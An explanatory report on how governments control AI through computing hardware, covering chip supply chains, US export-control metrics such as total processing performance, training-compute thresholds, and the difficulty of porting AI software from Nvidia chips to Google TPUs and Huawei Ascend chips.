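# Hardware diversity and portable software as a challenge to compute-based AI governance

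## How governments use computing hardware to govern AI

Compute-based AI governance uses rules about computing hardware to influence who can build and run AI systems, and at what scale. "Compute" is shorthand for the computing power that AI models need. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic AI relies on. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Others include Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon's Trainium, and Ascend, made by the Chinese company Huawei. Developers link thousands of accelerators to train a model, then use more for inference, which means running the finished model for its users.

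Governments already exploit this dependence, mainly through export controls, which forbid companies to send listed goods to certain countries or buyers without a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also applies them to goods that companies abroad make with US technology. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. Several governments also apply extra legal requirements to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

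Some proposals go much further. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) recommends that governments build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt frontier AI development worldwide. It suggests controls on specialised chips as one way to enforce a halt.

Such measures work best when there are few suppliers, because a government can then reach nearly every developer through a handful of firms. But more companies now design accelerators, more rent them out, and software is easier to move between different accelerators. How much control governments lose as a result depends on what made chips controllable in the first place.

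### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

The standard account is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute, by contrast, comes from physical objects. Sastry and colleagues argue that it is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply is concentrated.

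Large AI computing clusters are detectable because of their size. One example is an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking and cooling. A data centre on this scale can cover several football fields, and its owner needs permits and a large power connection. However, an operator could hide the machines underground or inside another industrial site. Even when a data centre is in plain view, an outside observer cannot tell which model is running there, so a regulator would still need the operator to monitor its customers' work and report on it.

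Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A developer must own accelerators or rent them, and a company that rents them out can cut off access at any time. A chip that is busy with one customer's work also can't do another's, whereas many people can use the same published algorithm at once.

Computing hardware is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and each model of chip has measurable specifications, such as operations per second, memory capacity and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. A rule can therefore set a numerical threshold, as US export rules do with a score called total processing performance. No comparable measure exists for the skill of a research team.

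The fourth property is market concentration. At the start of 2024, the Dutch company ASML made all the machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

Sastry and colleagues describe concentration as strengthening the other three properties, and they warn that market changes could affect governability. Hardware diversity affects some of these properties more than others. A 25-megawatt cluster stays visible whoever designed its chips, but exclusion is more fragile because a buyer refused by one vendor is shut out only if every other vendor refuses too.

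### From design to data centre

The company that designs an accelerator also supplies the software for programming it. Developers first wrote much of today's AI code for Nvidia's software platform, CUDA. Moving that code to another company's chips takes work, which gives customers a reason to stay with Nvidia. Researchers still largely do. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investment firm's count of the chips cited in AI papers, found that papers still cite start-ups' chips far less often than Nvidia's, and that the papers using start-ups' chips often have co-authors from the start-up itself.

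Some chip designers rely on the same supplier. Google sets the architecture of the TPU, but the American chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, according to Epoch AI's notes on method. Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, so OpenAI is a new chip designer using an established supplier.

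The next requirement is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes and which China cannot buy. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns. Some analysts think manufacturers could still make high-end chips without EUV, but with a considerable loss of efficiency.

The machines are used in foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC dominates this business. Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) puts its share of worldwide foundry revenue at 70.4% in the last quarter of 2025, against 7.1% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.2% for China's SMIC. The market-research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share at 72% in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026)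 reported in September that SMIC had since been closing in on Samsung. These revenue shares cover every sort of chip, including cheap ones, and so understate TSMC's position in AI. Epoch AI estimates its share of advanced manufacturing alone at about 90%.

A processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. A diagram in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* shows six positions for such stacks around the central chip of an Nvidia H100. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of chips from the leading US designers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

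Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. Leading accelerators use a TSMC process that places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. The foundry makes the processor roughly 16 weeks before shipment, and packaging follows about eight weeks later.

### Who sells accelerators and who owns them

Chips from different companies vary so much in speed that the number of chips is a misleading measure of computing capacity, so analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. The method, described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. This measures theoretical performance, and real performance can differ. Nvidia accounted for only about half of the chips sold but, by this measure, over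 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025.

The table below shows AI chip shipments across the field in the last quarter of 2025. The quantities come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, the percentages are calculated from them, and the last column draws on Epoch AI's overview.

| Designer | Compute shipped (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five | Manufacturing |
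|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | TSMC |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | TSMC |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | TSMC |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | TSMC |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | Separate chain |

Four American companies that all depend on TSMC supplied 97% of this compute. Nvidia's share was two-thirds. Its 90% share in early 2024 covered only GPUs and left out chips such as the TPU, so the two figures are not comparable and do not show that its lead has collapsed.

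Google's output has grown quickly since then. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and double the compute of the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But the compute that all designers together add each quarter also doubles about every nine months, so Google has roughly kept pace with the market since the end of 2025, and its share may have changed very little. Google used to keep TPUs in its own data centres but now sells them to outside customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that one of these customers, the AI company Anthropic, has demand for at least a million.

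Epoch AI estimates that the five largest data-centre operators, or "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total, most of it in TPUs. The company is both Nvidia's strongest challenger in chip design and the largest single owner of compute, so its rise has made chip design more diverse and ownership more concentrated.

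The leading developers mostly rent their compute. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out accelerators. There are early signs that the range of buyers is widening. In the quarter to January 2026, the five hyperscalers still provided slightly over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but Nvidia attributed most of its growth to other customers.

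Location matters as well as ownership, since a state can enforce its rules far more easily on a data centre within its borders. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins surveyed the sites where six large cloud companies offered GPUs for rent in October 2023. Only nine sites offered the H100, then the most powerful GPU, and eight of those were in the United States. The survey left out TPUs and could not measure how many chips each site had. Epoch AI more recently estimated, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

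Chinese companies' recorded holdings are just over 5% of the world's compute, excluding compute they rent abroad and smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. Much of the reported smuggling involves Nvidia chips. Large numbers of chips were therefore evading export controls while one American company still dominated the market, so it would be wrong to assume that control was complete before the market became more varied.

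### What counts as a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in the supply of compute that few actors control and where others could not quickly match what those actors provide.

EUV lithography is the clearest case. One company makes the machines, nothing else matches them, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. Advanced manufacturing comes close, although TSMC's rivals are no longer far behind in technique. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted that Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest generation, known as 2 nanometre, to market in early 2026, before TSMC did. Those chips were processors for personal computers and phones. Making accelerators by the million is harder, and neither company has yet taken much of that business from TSMC. HBM has three suppliers, so a buyer can in principle switch, but all three are effectively sold out and a newcomer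 would have to master a difficult process.

Chip design is a weaker chokepoint than any of these, because a customer refused by Nvidia can turn to AMD or Google if its software will run on their chips. Renting out chips is weaker still, because a new company can enter that business by buying chips and finding a building with enough power.

Replacement time is the hardest of the three to establish. Barnett and Scher list the time a country would need to produce AI chips domestically among the questions researchers have yet to answer. Shortages are a poor guide to replacement time. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four big US designers used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, and packaging held back the whole industry. TSMC then expanded and the shortage eased within the year, but TSMC kept its control of advanced packaging because the extra capacity was also its own.

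A government also cannot use a chokepoint on its own if its laws don't reach the firm that controls it. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so the United States needs either cooperation from their governments or rules that apply beyond its borders, such as the foreign direct product rule.

### Three kinds of diversity and two answers

People who speak of a more diverse chip market may have quite different developments in mind, and these have different consequences for control.

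Hardware diversity sometimes means more chip designers that use the same foundries and are subject to the same government. Google, Amazon, AMD and OpenAI are all American companies, and an export rule that sets a performance limit applies to their chips as it does to Nvidia's. The regulator has more companies to supervise and more kinds of chip to understand, but it can still regulate all the new suppliers.

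Separately, more firms are renting out compute, which can happen even if every chip still comes from Nvidia. This makes it harder to know who the user is. A chip designer may know which neocloud bought its accelerators but not who rents them a year later. The neocloud knows or could find out, so the power to exclude a customer passes to a company that may be small, new and subject to another country's laws.

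A separate supply chain outside US and allied control is the most serious of the three challenges, because the US government has no export licence to refuse when a Chinese company designs a chip, has it made in China and sells it to a Chinese customer. This chain is still small worldwide. Huawei accounted for about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, and a smaller share of their computing power. It matters much more within China, where Huawei overtook Nvidia over the past year as the main source of AI compute, at least on paper specifications. Epoch AI attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's official exports after the United States tightened its controls on the H20. Sastry and colleagues had listed such decoupling among the risks of compute governance, because controls give the targeted country a reason to develop its own replacements.

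Portable software affects governments' ability to govern AI through hardware. A developer whose code runs on several kinds of chip can switch from Nvidia's chips to Google's to save money, which doesn't concern regulators. The same flexibility would help a developer under sanctions switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

One view is that hardware diversity weakens control. A customer refused by one chip vendor or cloud provider can try another, so controls are only as strict as the least careful supplier. Every customer who moves to an uncontrolled chip also helps pay for its improvement and for software that makes later switches easier. The opposing view is that diversity spreads control over more firms without much reducing it. Rival chip designers still compete for the same TSMC capacity and for memory from the same three companies, and a legal duty that now applies to one seller can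 apply to ten. A government might even gain, since it would depend less on the cooperation of a single dominant company.

The disagreement is partly about facts, above all how fast the separate supply chain is growing and how easily leading models can move to it, and partly about how much control is enough. A government that wants to keep a rival some years behind can tolerate smuggling and a modest foreign chip industry as long as the gap in compute stays wide. A worldwide halt of the kind Barnett and Scher favour allows far less of either, because one large cluster outside the agreement could break it.

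## Measuring computing power across different chips

If an export rule listed products by name, a company could change a chip slightly and sell it under another name. A rule that covers ten designers must also compare chips that work quite differently inside. BIS deals with both problems through total processing performance (TPP), which it defines in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

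TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do each second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of the work of running a neural network. Data sheets count each as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. In practice, TPP is a chip's advertised speed in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) times the bit length, the number of binary digits in each input.

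Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so each chip has several speeds. BIS uses whichever number format gives the highest TPP. Halving the bit length often doubles the speed, which leaves TPP unchanged, but there are exceptions. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 918 teraflops at both 8 and 16 bits for Trillium, an earlier TPU. Trillium's TPP is therefore 14,688, based on the 16-bit figure.

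BIS uses the manufacturer's claimed theoretical peak, so anyone with a data sheet can calculate the score. The main source of error is sparsity, a shortcut that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. Nvidia advertises 3,958 teraflops for the H100 at 8 bits, but notes in a data sheet footnote that the speed is half that without sparsity. BIS counts only the lower, "dense" speed, which gives the H100 a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

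The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. Without the density test, a buyer could get round the TPP limit by using many small chips that each scored below 4,800. The H100's silicon measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. BIS also controls a second tier of weaker chips, which have a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

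These tests apply to GPUs, TPUs and custom chips, so BIS does not have to rewrite them when a new designer enters the market. But one part of the definition requires judgement, because a chip that scores below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

### Scoring chips from four companies

BIS now applies TPP to whole data centres as well. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November 2026 rule, gives a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Chips sent to a data centre need a licence if it provides more compute than this to companies based in China. The table shows how many chips of each kind are needed to reach that total, considering only the 4-, 8- and 16-bit formats that developers mostly use for large models. The last column multiplies the number of chips by the speed at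 which each one reads its memory.

| Chip | Peak dense speed (teraflops) | TPP | Chips to reach 12,000,000 | Memory bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 758 | 3.35 | 2,500 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 at 8 bits | 140,000 | 86 | 19.2 | 1,700 |
| Google TPU7x | 4,614 at 8 bits | 36,912 | 326 | 7.38 | 2,400 |
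| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,520 at 8 bits | 20,160 | 596 | 4.9 | 2,900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 at 16 bits | 12,032 | 998 | 3.2 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 5,068 | 4.0 | 20,300 |

TPP is easy to miscalculate for Nvidia's Rubin chip. Nvidia's specifications give two 4-bit speeds, 50,000 teraflops for inference and 35,000 for training. TPP is based on dense speed, and only the training figure is dense, so Rubin's TPP is 140,000. Using the inference figure would give 200,000. A standard rack of 72 Rubin chips has a total TPP of 10.1 million, so an operator would cross the threshold with its second rack.

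Published figures also change or conflict. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, and Nvidia now lists 19.2. For the Ascend 910C, Huawei's engineers have published a speed of 752 teraflops, while a company roadmap gives 800. The higher figure would raise its TPP to 12,800 and cut the number of chips needed from 998 to 938. The difference is small, but US regulators cannot easily find out which figure is right.

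TPP can be added across different chips, so a mixed data centre poses no special problem. An operator with 300 H100s, 100 TPU7x chips and 30 Rubins has 12.6 million TPP. None of the three groups would reach the threshold alone, and a rule that counted each vendor's chips separately would miss the total. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also counts chips in separate data centres together if a network lets them work as a single unit.

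### What the score leaves out

TPP measures only arithmetic performance. Google's Trillium has a TPP within 8% of an H100's, but Google Cloud lists its memory bandwidth at 1.64 terabytes per second, about half the H100's.

The speed at which a chip reads from memory matters most for inference. Each time a language model produces a token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read from memory the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. When the chip serves only a few users, it spends most of its time waiting for the weights to arrive. Training and processing a long prompt involve much more arithmetic for each byte the chip reads.

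Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within the limits of the 2023 rule, using the H100's silicon with most of its arithmetic speed disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 at which the second tier begins. Its density is 2.9, just under the other limit of 3.2, because its performance is low for such a large chip. But it reads memory faster than the H100, at 4 terabytes per second, and its links to other chips are just as fast.

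A simplified calculation can compare the inference speeds of the H20 and the H100. Suppose a model has 50 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 50 gigabytes, and that only reading the weights and doing arithmetic on them take time. An H20 can read the whole model 80 times a second and an H100 about 67 times, so the H20 is roughly 20% faster for a single user. A chip can serve several users each time it reads the weights, but every extra user adds about 100 billion operations per token. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 matches its total output at around 44. With many more users than that, the H100 produces up to nearly seven times as many tokens. The H20 is therefore poor for training but good for some kinds of inference, even though its TPP is only 15% of the H100's.

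The last column of the table shows how unusual this is. Enough chips to reach 12,000,000 TPP would have a combined memory bandwidth of 1,700 to 3,200 terabytes per second if they were any one of the first five models, which come from four companies, and over 20,000 if they were H20s. TPP is an acceptable guide to memory bandwidth as long as designers keep the two in the usual proportion, but Nvidia had a commercial reason to depart from that proportion with the H20.

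BIS closed the gap in April 2025 with a letter telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS would have to send another if a different designer copied the approach.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made memory bandwidth part of a general rule. The government was reopening chip sales to China, which supporters defend as a way to keep developers there on CUDA. BIS will now consider individual applications to export a chip to China if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It presumes denial for chips that reach either limit. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify, though the MI325X does so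 narrowly, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Google's TPU7x and newer TPU 8t exceed both limits. The TPU 8t's TPP of 50,400 is more than double the limit, but its bandwidth, given as 6,528 in Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, is over by less than half a percent.

The January rule defines memory bandwidth broadly. It includes memory inside and outside the chip's package, and a company must count any connection to memory that it leaves out of its figure for links. A designer can't get under the limit by moving memory somewhere else. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, so BIS no longer has to rely on the manufacturer's data sheet.

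Even so, the rule would not automatically cover another chip like the H20. It changed how BIS reviews licence applications but kept the definition of a controlled chip, which is based on TPP and density. A chip with low arithmetic performance and very fast memory could still fall outside that definition. The rule also caps each product's exports to China at half the TPP that its maker has shipped to American customers. Because BIS applies the cap to each product separately, every additional chip model it approves raises the total that China can buy.

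Exporters must report the speed of the links between chips, but the January rule sets no limit on it. Fast links matter in training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results. BIS's first rule, in October 2022, covered only chips with links of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the same arithmetic speed as the chips they replaced and links of 400 gigabytes per second. BIS dropped the link test in 2023. More tests would describe a chip better, but if controls apply only to chips that exceed every limit, each new limit gives designers another way to avoid the controls.

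### Thresholds on training operations

Other laws apply to the model and set a threshold on the total operations used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. California's law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶. The Bureau of Industry and Security also chose 10²⁶ when it tried to control exports of model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It never enforced that rule and formally withdrew most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports.

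A threshold set in total operations is the same whatever chip the developer uses. It measures work done, whereas TPP measures the hardware's capacity. A data centre with 12 million TPP of H100s, training at 16 bits and 40% of peak speed, would need just over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

The two measures also treat number formats differently. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, but the legal thresholds count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. A developer that trained at 8 bits on those H100s could reach 10²⁵ operations in about half the time, with no change in TPP. The choice of format matters far more on Rubin, whose dense 4-bit speed is nearly nine times its 16-bit speed.

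The most direct way to count training operations is from the model itself. For a standard language model, the total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate doesn't depend on the chip, but the regulator has to get both numbers from the developer.

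An outsider who wants to check the developer's figure may know only how many chips it used and for how long. The estimate is then:

operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the software achieves. It is never close to 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and it depends heavily on how well engineers have adapted their code to the chip. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s, but its total of 30.8 million chip-hours implies about 35%, so estimates can differ even when they use the developer's own figures. Huawei has reported 30% for a large model it trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

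Suppose an inspector finds records of 10 million chip-hours, about six weeks' work for 10,000 chips. If the chips were H100s running at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, the developer performed 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations and is over the EU threshold. If they were Ascend 910Cs at 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²⁴ and the developer is under it. An inspector who knew the chips were 910Cs but assumed the H100's 40% utilisation would get 1.1 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the developer was over the threshold.

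An error of a third matters a good deal to a developer close to a threshold, but less to a regulator trying to distinguish a model trained with 10²⁴ operations from one trained with 10²⁶. An inspector could use one assumption about utilisation in every case if a single chip were dominant, but when several are in use, the inspector needs test results for each chip and number format, and has to repeat the tests as the software improves.

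Compute can still be measured when hardware is diverse, but measuring it generally takes more work. Each new American chip requires reading another data sheet and running another set of laboratory tests, after which its TPP can be added to the same total as every other chip's. TPP's worst failure so far involved the H20, which came from the dominant supplier, so diversity did not cause it. Chips that no outsider can test are harder to measure. Google and Amazon publish specifications because they want customers to rent their chips, but a company that designs a chip only for its own use has no such reason. An American regulator can order an American company to hand over the figures, but for a Chinese chip it must rely on the maker's claims or obtain a chip and test it.

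## What it takes to move a model from one chip to another

A trained model consists of its weights and a program that applies them to an input. Any accelerator with enough memory can load the weights. Porting means making a model or its training code run on a different kind of accelerator, and most of the work goes into the program and the layers of software beneath it. The table lists the main components on three kinds of chip.

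| Layer | Nvidia GPU | Google TPU | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, PyTorch (through TorchTPU) | MindSpore, PyTorch (through torch_npu) |
| Compiler | PyTorch's own, XLA | XLA | Part of CANN |
| Language for kernels | CUDA, Triton | Pallas | AscendC |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | XLA, over Google's own links | HCCL |

### What transfers at each layer

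Most developers write models in a framework, usually PyTorch. An instruction to multiply two matrices looks the same in PyTorch whatever the chip, so framework code is the easiest part to move. But according to McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, PyTorch's developers test new features on CUDA first, and other chip companies have to keep catching up.

Google's first link between PyTorch and its TPUs, released in 2020, made developers mark which parts of their code to compile, and compiling was slow. In mid-2025 Google began building a replacement, TorchTPU, with Meta, and the two companies published its code in October 2026. A developer now moves a model to a TPU by changing "cuda" to "tpu" in the line that places the model on a chip. Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, reports that the 5,000 most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face run this way, though a model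 designed around GPUs won't reach a TPU's top speed without further changes. Amazon opened a public test of TorchNeuron, its own PyTorch link for Trainium chips, at the same time as the TorchTPU release, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026).

Many companies use a ready-made serving engine for inference instead of writing their own code. Two popular free engines already support TPUs. vLLM runs PyTorch models on them with no code changes, and SGLang runs DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and other model families, according to LMSYS (2026).

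The compiler turns the framework's operations into instructions for a particular chip. Developers rarely have to rewrite code at this stage, but their programs can run more slowly. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found that merging operations into larger blocks before sending them to the TPU made programs at least 50% faster than sending them one by one, and sometimes more than twice as fast. The compiler may also have to recompile the program whenever the input changes size, which is a problem for language models because prompts vary in length.

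Kernels are the hardest layer to move. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on one type of chip, and experts write the important ones by hand. The July 2026 version of Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) estimates that this takes two to eight weeks per kernel for each platform. At that rate, a port that needed 50 new kernels would take one expert two to eight years. A new generation of chips also arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes some of the work obsolete. Triton, a language that compiles for several vendors' chips, reduces the rewriting. Meta now has more than 8,000 kernels in Triton, more than it has in CUDA.

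A single missing kernel can hold up a whole port. When Meta's own chip lacked kernels for preparing data, the company had to run those steps on separate servers, and the response time for the slowest 1% of requests rose from 61 to 97 milliseconds. The models affected choose adverts and use over 200 preparation steps. Language models don't need most of these steps, so the problem is probably less severe for them.

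On Nvidia hardware, the NCCL library exchanges results between chips during training. Huawei's substitute is HCCL, which Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes as robust. An instruction to add up results from every chip can stay the same, but the best way to divide a model among chips depends on how they are connected. Google links each TPU directly to its neighbours in a two- or three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap round. Google's older software also required every chip to run the same program, so developers had to remove even small differences, such as having one chip keep a log. TorchTPU allows such differences.

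The new chip may also not support the model's number format. If it can't calculate with 8-bit floating-point weights, for example, an engineer can convert them to 16 bits, which doubles the memory they need, or to 8-bit integers, which may make the model less accurate. Some developers plan for this in advance. Hugging Face notes that DeepSeek chose an 8-bit format for one model with future Chinese chips in mind.

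Debugging is difficult partly because a correct port doesn't give identical results to the original. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order round them differently. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan et al., 2026), Huawei's test for Ascend kernels, normally accepts a kernel using the 16-bit format FP16 if its average error is below about 0.1% and its largest is below about 1%. An engineer has to decide whether a discrepancy is harmless rounding or a fault that could spoil a long training run. TorchTPU has a slow mode that runs one operation at a time, waiting for each to finish. This helps locate a fault on one chip, but is less useful for a fault that appears only when thousands of chips run at full speed.

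### Following attention from CUDA to other chips

Attention is the operation a language model uses to work out how much each token should draw on the others. The model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation is:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Here d is the length of each query. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for every pair of tokens, softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the last step uses those weights to take a weighted average of the values. A developer can write all of this in one line of PyTorch, and that line stays the same on any supported chip.

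The kernel beneath that line has to change. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the table of scores has 67 million entries and takes up 134 megabytes at 16 bits per entry, and a model has many such tables in every layer. Writing them to memory and reading them back would waste most of the chip's time. A fast kernel therefore works on small tiles that fit in memory on the chip itself, and keeps a running maximum and total to calculate the softmax in pieces. This method works on all three kinds of chip, but the size of the tiles and the way data is moved have to be reworked for each. Even customers who stayed with Nvidia had to restructure their kernels when its Hopper chips introduced a new way of fetching tiles.

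On a TPU, the main difficulty is the size of the parts, or heads, into which attention is split. Developers often use heads with a dimension (d) of 64, but current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at 128 or 256, according to Basile and colleagues. Developers can choose 128 for a new model, but a finished model has d built into its weights, so they have to accept some loss of speed when porting it.

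An Ascend 910B computes attention with two units, one that multiplies matrices and one that does the softmax. The matrix unit multiplies a tile of queries by a tile of keys and writes the scores to main memory. A transfer channel carries the scores to the second unit's buffer for the softmax, and the resulting weights go back to the matrix unit, which multiplies them by the values. The programmer must schedule these transfers explicitly and keep both units busy. Data moves at full speed only if each row is a multiple of 512 bytes. The programmer also writes a second program, which runs on the host computer and determines how the data is cut into tiles, and the two programs must be consistent.

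Engineers have to repeat this work as models change. Gao and colleagues point out that each new model family brings new versions of attention and expert routing (sending each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks), which need new tiling and scheduling for Ascend.

### How much speed a port loses

TPUs perform well on this measure. Google says TorchTPU reached up to 52% of peak arithmetic speed when training Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). The same article reports that Google says it tested the training software on up to 8,000 chips. Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 on H100s was 38% to 43%. The comparison suggests that PyTorch code can move to TPUs without a severe loss of efficiency, though it doesn't show that TPUs are more efficient, because the Llama model is 50 times larger and much harder to spread across chips.

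Ascend chips have lost more performance. DeepSeek engineers reportedly found that the 910C achieved up to 60% of the H100's inference performance, according to McMahon. The 910C is rated at about three-quarters of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic speed and 96% of its memory bandwidth. The hardware should therefore have allowed a better result, and the engineers expected improvements to Huawei's software to increase performance.

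### Huawei's alternative to CUDA

Huawei has been developing its counterpart to CUDA, called CANN, since at least 2019, when the United States put the company on a trade blacklist. It also has its own framework, MindSpore, but most developers already use PyTorch, so Huawei wrote an adapter called torch_npu. The adapter attaches to PyTorch through the same interface as TorchTPU and sits outside PyTorch's main code. A Huawei engineer said in 2024 that such adapters often become unstable because no automatic tests check whether changes to PyTorch will break them.

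Huawei also supports ONNX, a common file format for models. A developer can train a model on Nvidia chips, export it to ONNX and run it on Ascend, although some PyTorch operations don't export cleanly.

McMahon collected developers' complaints from 2024 and early 2025. An intern who had to use Ascend chips because his company was short of compute called the experience "a road full of pitfalls". He seldom found solutions online and sometimes needed Huawei's engineers to fix a problem. Others complained of disorganised documentation and little activity on Huawei's forums, and one predicted that CANN would not be mature until 2027. Huawei sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them rewrite CUDA training code. That can work for a few large customers, but Huawei could hardly do it for every developer in China.

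Huawei has since put some of CANN's code in public repositories, including a collection of the operators it ships to customers. Developers can study working kernels there and don't always have to wait for Huawei. They still have far fewer examples to learn from than CUDA programmers do.

### AI agents that write kernels

The same shortage of examples has limited AI models. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CANNBot-CAKE*, cite tests in which models wrote a working kernel at the first attempt 44% to 53% of the time in CUDA but at most 2.1% in AscendC. *AgenticCANN* (2026) found that standard models without added expert knowledge could not write an Ascend kernel that compiled, except for the simplest operations. *AscendCraft* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to the chip's strict rules on memory and synchronisation.

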